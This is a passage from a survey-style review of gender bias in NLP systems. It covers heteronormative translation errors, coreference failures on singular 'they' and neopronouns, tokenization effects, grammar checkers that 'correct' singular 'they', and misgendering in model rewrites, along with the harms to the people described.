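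This suggests that the system had been making mistakes specific to the LGBT reports. The size of the problem is unclear because the team published no separate starting score for that group. The group also includes transgender victims, and some of the changes removed gendered words, so the gain can't be attributed solely to better handling of same-sex couples.

A small set of minimal pairs could separate the two difficulties. In both "The patient's boyfriend called an ambulance after he fainted" and "The patient's brother called an ambulance after he fainted", "he" could refer to either of two men. If a system linked "he" to the patient only in the second sentence, the presence of two possible men could not explain the difference, and the word "boyfriend" must have led the system to treat the patient as a woman.

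### Translating "her wife"

The first difficulty also arises in translation into English. The Spanish word *su* can mean "his" or "her". French and Italian possessives agree in gender with the person or thing possessed, so the French *sa femme* can also mean either "his wife" or "her wife". A program translating from these languages has to work out whose wife is meant. In *La abogada besó a su esposa*, the feminine noun *abogada* shows that the lawyer is a woman, so the right translation is "The lawyer kissed her wife."

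In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) generated up to 3,000 such sentences in each of the three languages. They combined the masculine and feminine forms of 50 occupations with five templates, such as "X kissed Y" and "X met Y on a date", and six words for a partner, from "boyfriend" to "wife". In 2023 they ran the sentences through the translation services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They counted a translation as correct if "his" or "her" matched the gender of the person with the occupation.

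Amazon's service was the most accurate on sentences about same-gender couples. It got 51% of them right, compared with 100% of the sentences about different-gender couples.

A program that guessed would get about half of both kinds of sentence right, so guessing doesn't explain Amazon's scores of 51% on same-gender sentences and 100% on different-gender ones. A program could also score 100% on the different-gender sentences by ignoring the lawyer and always writing "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband", but it would then get every same-gender sentence wrong. Amazon's service behaved this way in about half of the same-gender sentences and followed the gender of the occupation word in the rest.

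The word for the partner made the largest difference. Stewart and Mihalcea fitted a logistic regression to the same-gender sentences to estimate how each property of a sentence changed the odds of a correct pronoun. The odds with "husband" or "wife" were about one-twentieth of those with "fiancé" or "fiancée". For a woman in an average occupation, in a French sentence translated by Amazon's service, their figures imply that the pronoun would be correct 79% of the time with "fiancée", 71% with "girlfriend" and 16% with "wife". They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that "his wife" and "her husband" are very common phrases in English, and that much of the available text dates from before same-sex couples could marry.

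Accuracy on same-gender sentences also varied by occupation. It was 15% for judges and 66% for athletes. Accuracy was lower for occupations with higher pay, older workers or more women, though these effects were much smaller than that of "wife". The odds of a correct pronoun fell by 17% for each standard deviation increase in income, 12% for age and 27% for the share of women. Stewart and Mihalcea suggest that the systems learned more conservative norms for occupations with older and better-paid workers.

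The researchers did not expect their result for the share of women in a job, and their analysis can't really explain it. A stereotype that nurses are women should help with a female nurse and her wife, because it favours "her", but hurt with a male nurse and his husband, because the job and the partner both wrongly suggest "her". The regression includes the person's gender and the share of women in the job, but not their combination, so it averages these two cases. It also uses American employment figures for sentences in three European languages.

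The study doesn't show whether these mistranslations are coreference errors. A program that writes "The lawyer kissed his wife" may have linked *su* to a man, or it may have produced "his wife" because that phrase is more common, without resolving whose wife she was. Stewart and Mihalcea lean towards the second explanation, a preference for fluent English over the meaning of the original. Either way, the mistranslation turns the lawyer into a man, and because the English word "lawyer" has no gender, nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake to the reader.

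### Recognising a couple from their conversation

A system sometimes has to recognise that two people are a couple before it can link two mentions of the same person. In "Tom and Greg were late. Tom's husband had lost the tickets", "Tom's husband" is Greg, but a system can make that link only if it treats marriage between two men as possible. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether language models recognise romance equally well between people of any gender.

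They used dialogues from film scripts, each between a man and a woman, and asked the model to choose the relationship from 13 options. "Lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" counted as romantic. To compare genders, they kept the 271 dialogues without words like "sir" or "ma'am" that would reveal a speaker's gender. They then replaced the characters' names, choosing up to 30 first names for each of four racial or ethnic groups, ranging from almost always male to almost always female, and trying every pair. The rest of each dialogue stayed the same, so a change in the answer had to come from the names.

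The models, all from 2023, were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. They recognised fewer of the romantic relationships when both names had the same gender, and the fewest when both were men's names. Swapping the man's and the woman's names made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't reacting to a mismatch between a name and a typically male or female way of speaking.

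The results for different groups of names support the view that gender was the cause. A simple classifier could identify a name's gender from Llama 2 7B's internal representation of it 99.9% of the time for White names, 96.4% for Black names and 80.5% for Hispanic names. For Asian names it did no better than always choosing the more common gender. The gap between two women and a mixed couple was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, where the model had less information about gender, than for White and Black names.

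As a baseline, the researchers replaced both names with "X" and "Y". Llama 2 7B recognised 68.9% of the romantic relationships, Llama 2 13B 30.2% and Mistral 20.3%. When only one speaker had a name, Llama 2 7B recognised romance more often when the name was a woman's. With White names in the original roles, for example, recall was 68.9% with a woman's name and 63.9% with a man's. A general association between women and romance may therefore explain part of the low recall for pairs of men. It can't explain why recall was lower for two women than for a man and a woman, because two women's names should then have produced the highest recall.

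The baseline also shows how little information Llama 2 7B, the smaller Llama model, extracted from the dialogues. About 79% of them were romantic, so a program that assigned the label "romantic" at random would be right about 79% of the times it used it. Without names, Llama 2 7B was right 80% of the time when it chose a romantic label. A model that extracts so little from the words may rely more heavily on the names, and a better model might depend on them much less.

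The main limit of the study is that its test set contained no dialogues between same-gender lovers, so every "same-gender couple" was a man and a woman under new names. If two women or two men in love talk differently in films, the study doesn't test whether the models would recognise them. Some dialogues may also contain hints about a speaker's orientation, such as a mention of loving "him", that clash with the new names.

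Someone who accepts base rates as evidence could defend the models here. Two men talking in a film are more often friends or colleagues than lovers, so without clear evidence of romance it is reasonable to consider friendship first. This defence doesn't work for the translation services, because *abogada* and *esposa* establish that both people are women, and statistics about couples can't justify "his". So the translation study is stronger evidence of a heteronormative error, although it covers only short, artificial sentences.

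### Evidence from newer models

All the systems in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated either study on newer ones, so the translation results in particular may be out of date. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) compared five widely used translation systems with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, on the gender of people with various occupations in German. GPT-4o mini made the fewest gender errors, but the test wasn't about couples.

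Studies of how language models write show that systems later than those of 2023 still assume a couple is a man and a woman. In one rewrite reported in *ProText* (2026), a GPT model changed "the husband" of a person called Eli to "her husband". For *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, write short love stories about a nurse, with about 200 stories for each of several openings. Three other language models then judged the genders of each couple.

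| Opening given to the model | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, then "her partner" | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, then "his partner" | 68.3% | 19.9% |

(The judges found some couples unclear.)

The model treated "partner" very differently after "his" than after "her", although the word fits a man or a woman equally well. Rios-Sialer interprets this as an association between male nurses and same-sex relationships, which would be a stereotype about men in a mostly female job. The experiment covered only nurses, so it can't show whether the model would treat "partner" the same way for a male mechanic.

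The judges also read the nurse as a woman in about 12% of the stories that began with "the nurse and his partner". In one of them, the nurse goes to "her 6 AM shift", and a man called Marcus watches a woman called Sarah sleep between double shifts. The model continued the story as if "his" referred to someone other than the nurse, much as a coreference system might take "her" in "The lawyer kissed her wife" to refer to someone other than the lawyer.

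## Singular "they", neopronouns and people whose pronouns change

Many non-binary people use singular "they", and some use a neopronoun such as "xe" or "ze". Other people change their pronouns when they transition, or go by "he" on some occasions and "she" on others. A coreference system can overlook an unfamiliar pronoun, take "they" to mean a group, or treat one person with two pronouns as two people.

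To test systems on texts with singular "they", neopronouns and people whose pronouns change, Cao and Daumé built GICoref ("Gender Inclusive Coreference"), the 95-document collection mentioned in the first section. It contains English Wikipedia articles about people with non-binary identities, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and stories from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, used with the writers' permission. Cao and Daumé report that 27% of the pronouns are "he", 20% "she", 35% "they" and 18% neopronouns.

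Both researchers annotated every document separately and then settled their differences. Their versions agreed closely (LEA F1 of 92%), and most differences were mentions that one of them had overlooked. They found only about three truly ambiguous references, so a careful reader can nearly always tell who is meant.

### Overlooked pronouns

In one GICoref document, someone called Vasold wins a contest, and then "ze spoke with the school newspaper about zir surprise at winning". "Ze" and "zir" both refer to Vasold. Hugging Face's system treated "ze" as a new person, while Stanford's rule-based program didn't mark "ze" as a mention.

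The table shows how many of the pronouns in GICoref each system found, whether or not it then linked them to the right person.

| System | "He" and "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
| Stanford, rule-based | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford, statistical | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
| Stanford, neural | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

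Together with the pronoun shares above, these rates imply that on average the systems missed about a fifth of all the pronouns, and that three-quarters of the missed ones were neopronouns.

One would expect a rate of exactly zero from a program that looks up pronouns in a fixed list, although Cao and Daumé didn't trace the cause. Some errors begin earlier, when software divides the text into words. The program Cao and Daumé used for this step separates "they're" into "they" and "'re", but it often left "xey're" in one piece.

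These systems date from 2020 or earlier. Some newer ones, such as LingMess, have the same weakness. Gautam and colleagues found that LingMess almost never linked "xe" to anyone.

### "They" taken as plural

English speakers have used "they" for one person of unknown gender, as in "A student forgot their backpack", since the late 1300s. Its use for a non-binary person dates to at least the 1950s. A system may handle the older use and still fail on the newer one.

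Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, used a set of sentences called WinoNB to test whether coreference systems recognize singular "they". They rewrote sentences from Winogender, WinoBias and two other collections of Winograd-style puzzles so that each mentions a group and one named person. In "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they knew it was too late", "they" refers to the paramedics, but if the ending is changed to "were already dead", it refers to Riley.

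WinoNB has 4,077 templates, almost evenly divided between the two meanings, and the researchers filled them with 15 different names. A fluent English speaker resolved 96 out of a sample of 100 correctly. In another version, the word "someone" replaces the name. These are the shares of sentences that five systems resolved correctly:

| System | "They" is a group | "They" is a named person | "They" is "someone" |
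|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, 2016 | 95.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Hugging Face | 98.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Neural, 2018 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 41.6% |
| BERT | 84.6% | 14.5% | 61.8% |
| SpanBERT | 92.4% | 6.7% | 49.0% |

A program that always linked "they" to the group would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so high scores for groups are not evidence of understanding. The first three systems come close to those scores.

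BERT's better score with named people may only reflect a weaker preference for groups. It chose the named person in 14.5% of the sentences where that was right. It was wrong in 15.4% of the sentences about groups, and most of those errors could also be cases of choosing the named person. A system that picked the person in about 15% of all sentences, regardless of their content, would get nearly the same scores. The same is true of SpanBERT.

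The last column shows that three of the systems can link "they" to one person, but they did so far more often for "someone" than for a named person. In the sentences adapted from Winogender, BERT made about 7.5% more errors with names traditionally given to boys than with other names. Baumler and Rudinger suggest that systems associate boys' names with "he" more strongly than girls' names with "she".

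Grammar checkers can make the same mistake more visibly. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin, 2023) describes systems that "correct" "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists", or change "their" to "his" when it refers to Alex. Changing the pronouns in 195 test sentences to singular "they" lowered the scores of the three systems tested by 6.2 to 9.5 points.

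### One person treated as two

Suppose Kai uses both "he" and "she", and a profile says: "Kai teaches physics. He studied in Leeds, and she also coaches the swimming team." A rule-based program that requires gender agreement can't put "he" and "she" in the same cluster, so it has to treat "she" as a new person or link it to somebody else. A mention-ranking system has no such rule and could link each pronoun to "Kai" separately. But if it has learned to associate "Kai" with men, it may give the link between "Kai" and "she" a low score.

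One GICoref sentence begins "As the son of a military father, she faced many challenges". The grammar makes it clear that "she" is the son, but neither the Hugging Face system nor Stanford's rule-based program linked the two. Cao and Daumé also tried a made-up example in which Tom and Mary are at home and "Tom regards herself in the mirror". "Herself" has to refer to Tom, the subject of its clause, but both systems linked it to Mary. In these sentences, the gender mismatch outweighed grammar that allows only one reading.

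A change of name can also make one person look like two, and annotators have to decide what counts as the same person. Cao and Daumé treated a drag performer and the performer's stage persona as one person, as they would a rapper with a stage name. They did not apply this to a film character played by several actors.

They also marked every incorrect reference to a person, including misgendering and the use of a transgender person's former name. In one story, a pupil called Frisk uses "they", but the teacher calls Frisk "Felix" and "he". A classmate objects, and the teacher replies that "his name is whatever is on the sheet". To follow the conversation, a system has to work out that the teacher means Frisk. But if the answer key puts "Felix" and "his" in Frisk's cluster, the system gets credit for treating those words as ordinary ways of referring to Frisk.

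No metric at the time could score such references, and no system labelled them as incorrect. Cao and Daumé therefore scored the systems twice, once with the incorrect references in the person's cluster and once with them in a separate one. The results differed by less than 0.2 points, because only 0.6% of the references to people were incorrect. These errors will hardly affect a score that counts every mention equally, however much they matter to the person.

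Translation metrics have a similar problem. Cao and Daumé changed every "she" to "he" in correct English translations from a series of standard tests. The usual score, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by only 0.67% on average.

GICoref shows that systems can treat someone whose pronouns change as more than one person, but Cao and Daumé didn't report how often this happened. Comparing this problem with those involving singular "they" and neopronouns would require a separate score for people whose pronouns change.

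### Scores for whole documents

The five systems' F1 scores on GICoref ranged from 32.5% to 34.3%. The Stanford neural system scored 34.2%, compared with about 60% on the standard OntoNotes test. All five had higher precision than recall.

Overlooked pronouns explain only part of the low recall. A system must find both mentions to link them, so one that finds four-fifths of the mentions can make at most about 64% of the links, if the missed mentions are evenly spread. The systems' recall was 22% to 29%, so about half of the missing links must have other causes, including errors in linking the pronouns they did find.

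The type of text is probably another cause. The systems had learned mostly from news and similar documents, while GICoref includes fan fiction and magazine articles. A change of genre can by itself lower a score sharply, as it did with the reports of violent deaths in the previous section. To measure the effect of the pronouns alone, researchers would need versions of the GICoref documents in which everyone is "he" or "she".

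Researchers have replaced the gendered pronouns in a Danish text collection with neutral ones. According to *Transforming Dutch* (2024), a study of gender-neutral pronouns in Dutch, the Danish system's CoNLL score fell only slightly. The system may have handled the new pronouns well, or pronouns may make up too small a share of the mentions to affect the score much.

### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have published GICoref scores for the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent test, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), used 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". People and models classified each pronoun as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or singular, meaning one specific person. In one comment, the writer complains about "seeing them post on social media" when they haven't answered an email. An earlier comment by the same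 writer shows that "them" refers to a single artist.

The 73 human participants each labelled 48 comments. They were all women aged 20 to 27, because Hartmann expected this group to do best. More than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled the whole set.

| Participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, with web search | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with access to the discussion | 93.6% |
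| GPT-5, with the discussion on request | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with web search | 91.7% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Average of the 20 best attentive people | 78.5% |

Kimi K3 was still less accurate on singular "they" than on plural "they", while people had little difficulty with either. People's most common errors involved generic "they", partly because many participants ignored the instruction to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural. On singular "they", Kimi K3 was not significantly less accurate than the best of the attentive participants.

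This is a large improvement on the systems in WinoNB, but the tasks are different. Hartmann's prompt explained that "they" can be singular and asked only which kind it was. A model that labels "they" as singular might still link it to the wrong person. Hartmann's "singular" category also combines non-binary people with people whose gender the writer doesn't know or mention, so the results don't show how well models handle a named person who uses "they". Hartmann left out comments where the meaning was unclear.

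Models can also find the wrong context. When GPT-5 could open the rest of the discussion and was not told to do so sparingly, it opened it for 106 comments, only 28 of which needed it. Its accuracy was 84% when it opened the discussion and 94% when it did not. Some of this difference may be because it opened the discussion for harder comments. But on the comments that did depend on context, GPT-5 also did better in a run without access to the discussion than in either run with access.

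Neopronouns remain harder for models. An earlier test called MISGENDERED gave models a statement such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a blank for the pronoun. The statement listed every form, so the model only had to choose the right one. Models from before 2023 were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to between 45% and 65%.

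Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, updated this test and ran it on GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. The newer models were notably more accurate with "he", "she" and "they", but inconsistent with neopronouns. Success with one pronoun doesn't guarantee success with another, which is also true on RUFF, a test that adds a second person with a different pronoun.

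Tang and colleagues also had the models infer a person's gender from a pronoun. In "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often", the expected answer is "non-binary", and a model that answers "male" has presumably relied on the name. Testing whether a model relies on the name or the pronoun is useful, but the expected answers are correct only if everyone who uses "xe" is non-binary and everyone who uses "she" is female. That isn't always true, so an answer marked wrong may still be right about the person.

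### Models that write only the pronouns they are given

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 language models, from GPT-2 to Claude 4 Sonnet, with 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. The index averages seven scores, including scores for the tone of the models' writing and their accuracy in mathematics.

To score pronoun use, the researchers gave each model 2,200 openings that used one set of pronouns and ended in "and". They then measured the share of pronouns in the continuation that came from the same set. Claude 4 averaged 75%, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-4 65%. GPT-2 scored 22% and Zephyr, a small model from 2023, 19%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored low, but almost half of its continuations contained no pronoun, rather than a wrong one.

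The final score combines the 11 accuracies as

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. This measures how even the results are. A model that is right 20% of the time with every pronoun gets a perfect 1. A model with 90% for "he", "she" and "they" and 60% for all eight neopronouns gets about 0.84, although it misgenders people much less often. The average accuracy is therefore more informative for someone choosing a model.

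Another part of the test used openings with no pronoun, such as "My friend is a doctor". None of the 22 models continued with a neopronoun. After sentences about jobs, "they" rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns. Claude 4 used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%.

Replacing a stated "xe" with "he" is an error because the text gives the person's pronoun, while choosing "she" for an unspecified friend is at most a skewed guess. Shan and colleagues' fairness score for this part treats equal use of all the gendered pronouns and neopronouns as the ideal, which is debatable because few people use any particular neopronoun. The low use of "they" is harder to defend, since "they" would avoid guessing the friend's gender.

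The mathematics test is more encouraging. Shan and colleagues rewrote 100 word problems with each set of pronouns. The strongest models solved about as many with "xe", "ze" or "thon" as with "he", so an unfamiliar pronoun didn't stop them from understanding the problem. But each problem named only one person, so the models rarely had to decide who the pronoun referred to.

### Rarity in the training text

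The simplest explanation for all these failures is that systems have seen too few examples. Cao and Daumé searched 13 English collections annotated for coreference and found no neopronouns; the only "hir" was almost certainly a typo for "his". Baumler and Rudinger looked at 100 OntoNotes sentences containing "they" or "them" and found none in which the word clearly referred to a specific person. In a few, it referred to an institution, such as Kraft Foods.

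News text from this period probably had few examples of singular "they". The *Washington Post* accepted it in its style guide only in late 2015, and the Associated Press in early 2017. Wikipedia, part of BERT's original training text, had begun to encourage it by 2017. Baumler and Rudinger think this may be why BERT did better than the systems trained only on OntoNotes. This is possible, but given the scores above, it isn't clear that BERT had learned when "they" is singular.

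Lund and colleagues suggest that their grammar checkers changed singular "they" because plural uses were much more common in the training data. Adding artificial sentences with singular "they" reduced the problem, which supports this explanation.

### Rare words in pieces

Neopronouns are also at a disadvantage because of how language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. In byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

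Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, compared how this method divides different pronouns:

| Set | Subject | Object | Possessive | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | him + self |
| she | she | her | her | her + self |
| xe | xe | x + em | x + ir | x + ir + self |
| fae | f + ae | fa + er | fa + er | fa + ers + elf |
| thon | th + on | th + on | th + ons | th + ons + self |

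Forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns. A token like "em" or "on" also occurs in many unrelated words, so the model has to learn from context when it is part of a pronoun.

The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, on sentences like those in MISGENDERED. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose the right pronoun 96.8% of the time for people who use "he", 71.6% for "she" and 0.7% for "xe". The largest, with 1.4 billion, was no better with "xe" (0.3%).

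The models also treated "xe" and its forms as if they were not pronouns. The smallest model used the wrong grammatical case 78.6% of the time. It also rated sentences with an extra word before the pronoun, like "the xe" or "these xe", as more probable than the correct version 85.0% of the time. Models that made more of these errors with a pronoun also tended to misgender people more. This correlation can't show that splitting words into pieces causes misgendering, because rare words are both more likely to be split and harder to learn.

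To separate the two causes, Ovalle and colleagues further trained two versions of the smallest model on the same Wikipedia biographies, 10% of which they had altered to use "xe". One version kept the original tokens, while the other had a new, whole token for each form of the pronoun.

| Version of the model | Right pronoun for "xe" | Wrong case | Extra word before the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
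| Before further training | 0.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Trained with the original tokens | 14.5% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Trained with whole tokens | 37.8% | 56.9% | 27.0% |

More examples helped both versions, so rarity matters. Because the texts were the same, the further gain from 14.5% to 37.8% must come from the new tokens. The version with whole tokens reached 53.6% when the researchers trained only its token vectors.

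This is good evidence that splitting neopronouns into several tokens makes them harder to learn, at least for a very small model. Splitting can't be the main reason for the failures with "they", which is a common word and normally a single token. Scale and training may overcome the difficulty, since the largest FLAN-T5 models did almost as well with "xe" as with "he" on WinoPron.

### Assumptions in the design

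Developers choose which texts to annotate, what to tell the annotators and which lists of words a program consults, so their choices cause some of the rarity of singular "they" and neopronouns. Seven of the 13 collections that Cao and Daumé examined gave annotators examples with pronouns. These examples contained "he" 37 times, "she" 9 times and "they" 7 times, but "they" never referred to a specific person, and there were no neopronouns.

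To see what researchers assumed about gender, Cao and Daumé randomly sampled 150 papers containing the word "gender" from the main archive of research on language processing. Of these, 22 were about coreference. Some questions didn't apply to every paper, so the number of papers counted varies by question.

| | Coreference papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes gender in language from social gender | 1 of 18 | 3 of 27 |
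| Assumes that people are either male or female | 17 of 18 | 78 of 84 |
| Assumes that a person's gender never changes | 14 of 14 | 70 of 74 |
| Considers neopronouns or "they" for a specific person | 1 of 14 | 2 of 56 |

Two of the papers with these assumptions were by Daumé himself. The coreference sample is small, and all the papers are from 2020 or earlier, before most of the tests in this section. A paper's assumptions also don't fully determine what its system does. For instance, Lee and colleagues' neural system has no explicit gender feature, so any such assumption has to come from its training data.

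When a program does use a list of genders, errors in the list affect it directly. Cao and Daumé looked up 104 non-binary people from Wikipedia in Bergsma and Lin's noun list, usually by first name because the list rarely included the full name. For the 36 people who use only "he" or only "she", the list gave the matching gender half the time. For the 41 who use "they", it gave "masculine" in 39% of cases, "feminine" in 32%, and "plural", the only label that corresponds to "they", in 5%. The list has no label for someone who uses "xe", so a program using it can at best leave that person's gender blank.

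## Effects on the people described

People usually see only what a program produces from a coreference system's links, such as search results, a table of a job applicant's experience or a summary of a meeting. A wrong link can attach a fact to the wrong person or give someone the wrong gender. Researchers have measured some of these effects in software output, but they have only argued that others occur, including the most serious ones.

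### From a wrong link to a wrong output

Cao and Daumé describe several ways in which this can happen. If a search engine ranks pages partly by how often they mention a person, it has to know which pronouns refer to that person. Suppose that a page about Noor, who uses "xe", contains the name twice and forms of "xe" 18 times. A system that resolves the pronouns counts 20 mentions, while one that can't link "xe" to anyone counts two. A page that names Noor three times in passing would then rank higher. (The numbers are invented, and Cao and Daumé don't claim that any particular search engine works this way.)

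Coreference errors can affect job applicants when hiring software extracts jobs, dates and skills from CVs. If a candidate has transitioned, one part of an application may use "she" and another "he". If the software treats the candidate as two people, it will leave out some of the candidate's jobs. Most CVs contain no third-person pronouns, so the risk is probably greater with reference letters and professional biographies.

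A grammar checker can use coreference to test whether a pronoun agrees with its antecedent. Someone who writes a third-person autobiography using "hir" and "hirself" may then see every reference to themselves marked as a mistake.

A program that summarises or rewrites a text has to keep track of who did what. If it links "she" to the nurse in "The nurse thanked the surgeon because she had stayed late", the summary may credit the nurse with the surgeon's extra hours. It may also add a pronoun where the original had only a name or a job title, and must then choose which pronoun to use. Translation programs have to make the same choice, which leads to errors like the mistranslations of "her wife".

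Like those mistranslations, a wrong pronoun in a rewrite doesn't always come from a wrong coreference link. Most of the measurements below therefore cover wrong outputs, whatever their cause.

Researchers sort the harms into categories. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines a quality-of-service harm as one in which a system works less well for some social groups. It defines opportunity loss as unequal access to the information or resources that people need to take part in society. With erasure and stereotyping, this gives four categories:

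| Category | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer service | A grammar checker makes more mistakes in sentences with singular "they" | Measured |
| Erasure | It changes "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists" | Measured |
| Stereotyping | A summary of an ambiguous message makes "she" the nurse | Measured |
| Lost opportunity | A hiring program misses the earlier jobs of someone who has transitioned | Argued |

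One error can belong to several categories. Cao and Daumé classify the search example as both poorer service and erasure. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) illustrates lost opportunity with research on other kinds of software, such as advertising systems that withhold housing offers from people because of their race.

### What non-binary respondents expected

For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI, recruited through social media and mailing lists. Most respondents were researchers, software engineers or students. Sixteen used "they", and six used more than one set of pronouns. All but two were white, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

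Dev and colleagues had 19 respondents try a public demonstration of a coreference system, then asked whether they could see or think of cases in which current technology could have an undesirable outcome for non-binary genders. Sixteen said yes. One had entered a sentence about Alice Smith, who plays for a soccer team, followed by "They scored the most goals of any player last season", and the system linked "They" to the team rather than to Smith. Others expected systems to apply "he" or "she" to people who use neither, to ignore neopronouns, or to call a transgender woman "it".

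They also described practical consequences:

- A program that ranks people by how often a text cites them could miss references to someone who uses "xe".
- Software that fills in a lease could write "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they", who must then sign an incorrect document or lose the home.
- A search of legal records could undercount discrimination against non-binary people because it seldom links "they" to one person.
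- A hiring system could credit a person's achievements to a group.

Respondents rated the severity of these harms from 1 ("No impact on lives") to 5 ("Significantly hinders lives"). Of those who answered, 53% chose 4 or 5 for harms to how people are represented, such as misgendering, and 50% did so for lost resources or opportunities. Among coreference resolution, machine translation, and software that finds names in text, respondents most often ranked translation as the most harmful.

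The survey is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but it can't show how often these problems happen. The error with Alice Smith is an observation, while the lease is a scenario a respondent imagined when asked what could go wrong. Dev and colleagues treat the survey as a trial of their questions and say the narrow sample limits their conclusions. People who know less about AI, or who depend on translation software every day, might describe different problems.

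### Grammar checkers

The clearest measurements of poorer service come from Lund and colleagues, whose three grammar checkers did worse on sentences with singular "they". They also swapped masculine and feminine words in a larger set of 556 sentences, which shows how much any change of gender affects the scores:

| System | Change with singular "they" | Change with masculine and feminine swapped |
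|---|---|---|
| GECToR | −9.5 points | −0.3 points |
| BART | −6.2 points | +0.2 points |
| EditScorer | −6.4 points | −1.0 points |

The score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, so unnecessary corrections lower it more than missed mistakes do. The changes in the last column are small, so altering the sentences was probably not itself the problem.

A linguist read the corrections made by a version of GECToR, a grammar-correction model, that had been trained further on ordinary text. In 32 of the 195 sentences with singular "they", about one in six, the model had made the person plural, substituted a gendered pronoun or changed "themself" to "themselves". Only three of the 32 sentences had just the change from "themself" to "themselves".

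Some style guides still reject singular "they", and someone who follows them might agree with a few of these corrections. Lund and colleagues answer that a grammar checker should accept the widest use of the pronoun, because otherwise people who use "they" can't refer to themselves correctly. Even those style guides don't justify changing Alex's "their" to "his", since nothing in the sentence shows that Alex is a man.

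Lund and colleagues suggest that such differences could also cause people to lose opportunities. In their example, a grammar checker works less well on texts with masculine pronouns, so letters of recommendation for men contain more mistakes and make a worse impression. Their results give little support to this example, because the differences between masculine and feminine pronouns were so small. A letter about someone who uses "they" is a more plausible case, but Lund and colleagues didn't test whether writers accept the wrong corrections or whether readers notice them.

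### Rewriting a text

People often ask a chatbot to rewrite a message, and they expect the people in it to stay the same. *ProText*, which four researchers at Apple published in March 2026, tests whether the people described stay the same after a rewrite. A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote its 640 texts, which average 66 words. Each text is mainly about one person, identified by a name (200 texts), an occupation (180), a title such as "Mrs" (130) or a family word such as "husband" (130). Some of these words are typically male, some typically female and some neutral. The text uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the person.

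In late April 2025, the team had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text in a journalistic style and again in a more humorous one, producing 2,560 rewrites. Another language model labelled the pronouns in the rewrites, and the researchers checked the labels. They counted a rewrite as wrong if it changed a person's gender or added a gender that the original hadn't given. Using "they" or leaving out the pronoun was always acceptable.

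When the original text contained "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, the models often invented a gender. They tended to call nurses "she" and doctors "he", and they used "he" more often than "she" for people with neutral descriptions, such as "healthcare worker". In one text, a social worker with no stated gender visits to discuss ramps and rails for a grandmother's house. Gemini's humorous version mentions "her presence" and calls the social worker a "nice lady".

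The models sometimes made the opposite change, from "he" to "they". They did this for a male florist and a male hairdresser, but the researchers saw no such change when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The scoring rules allow these changes, although replacing "he" removes the evidence that a man does the job.

The researchers also noticed errors that the test wasn't designed to find. Gemini turned one journalist, whom the text called "they", into several "journalists", and a roofer into "these guys". GPT-4o made the writer of a message about hunting a man. Other rewrites assumed that a couple consists of a man and a woman:

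- In the GPT-4o rewrite mentioned earlier, Eli's husband becomes "her husband".
- Someone writes that "Kelsey and I are getting married" and looks forward to calling her "my wife". In Gemini's version, Kelsey has agreed "to make an honest man out of me".
- Someone writes that Emma has broken up with them, and Gemini calls Emma "his partner".

Only the first of these originals suggests a same-sex couple, because Eli is usually a man's name. The other two don't give the writer's gender, so the models ruled out a same-sex couple without changing anything the text stated.

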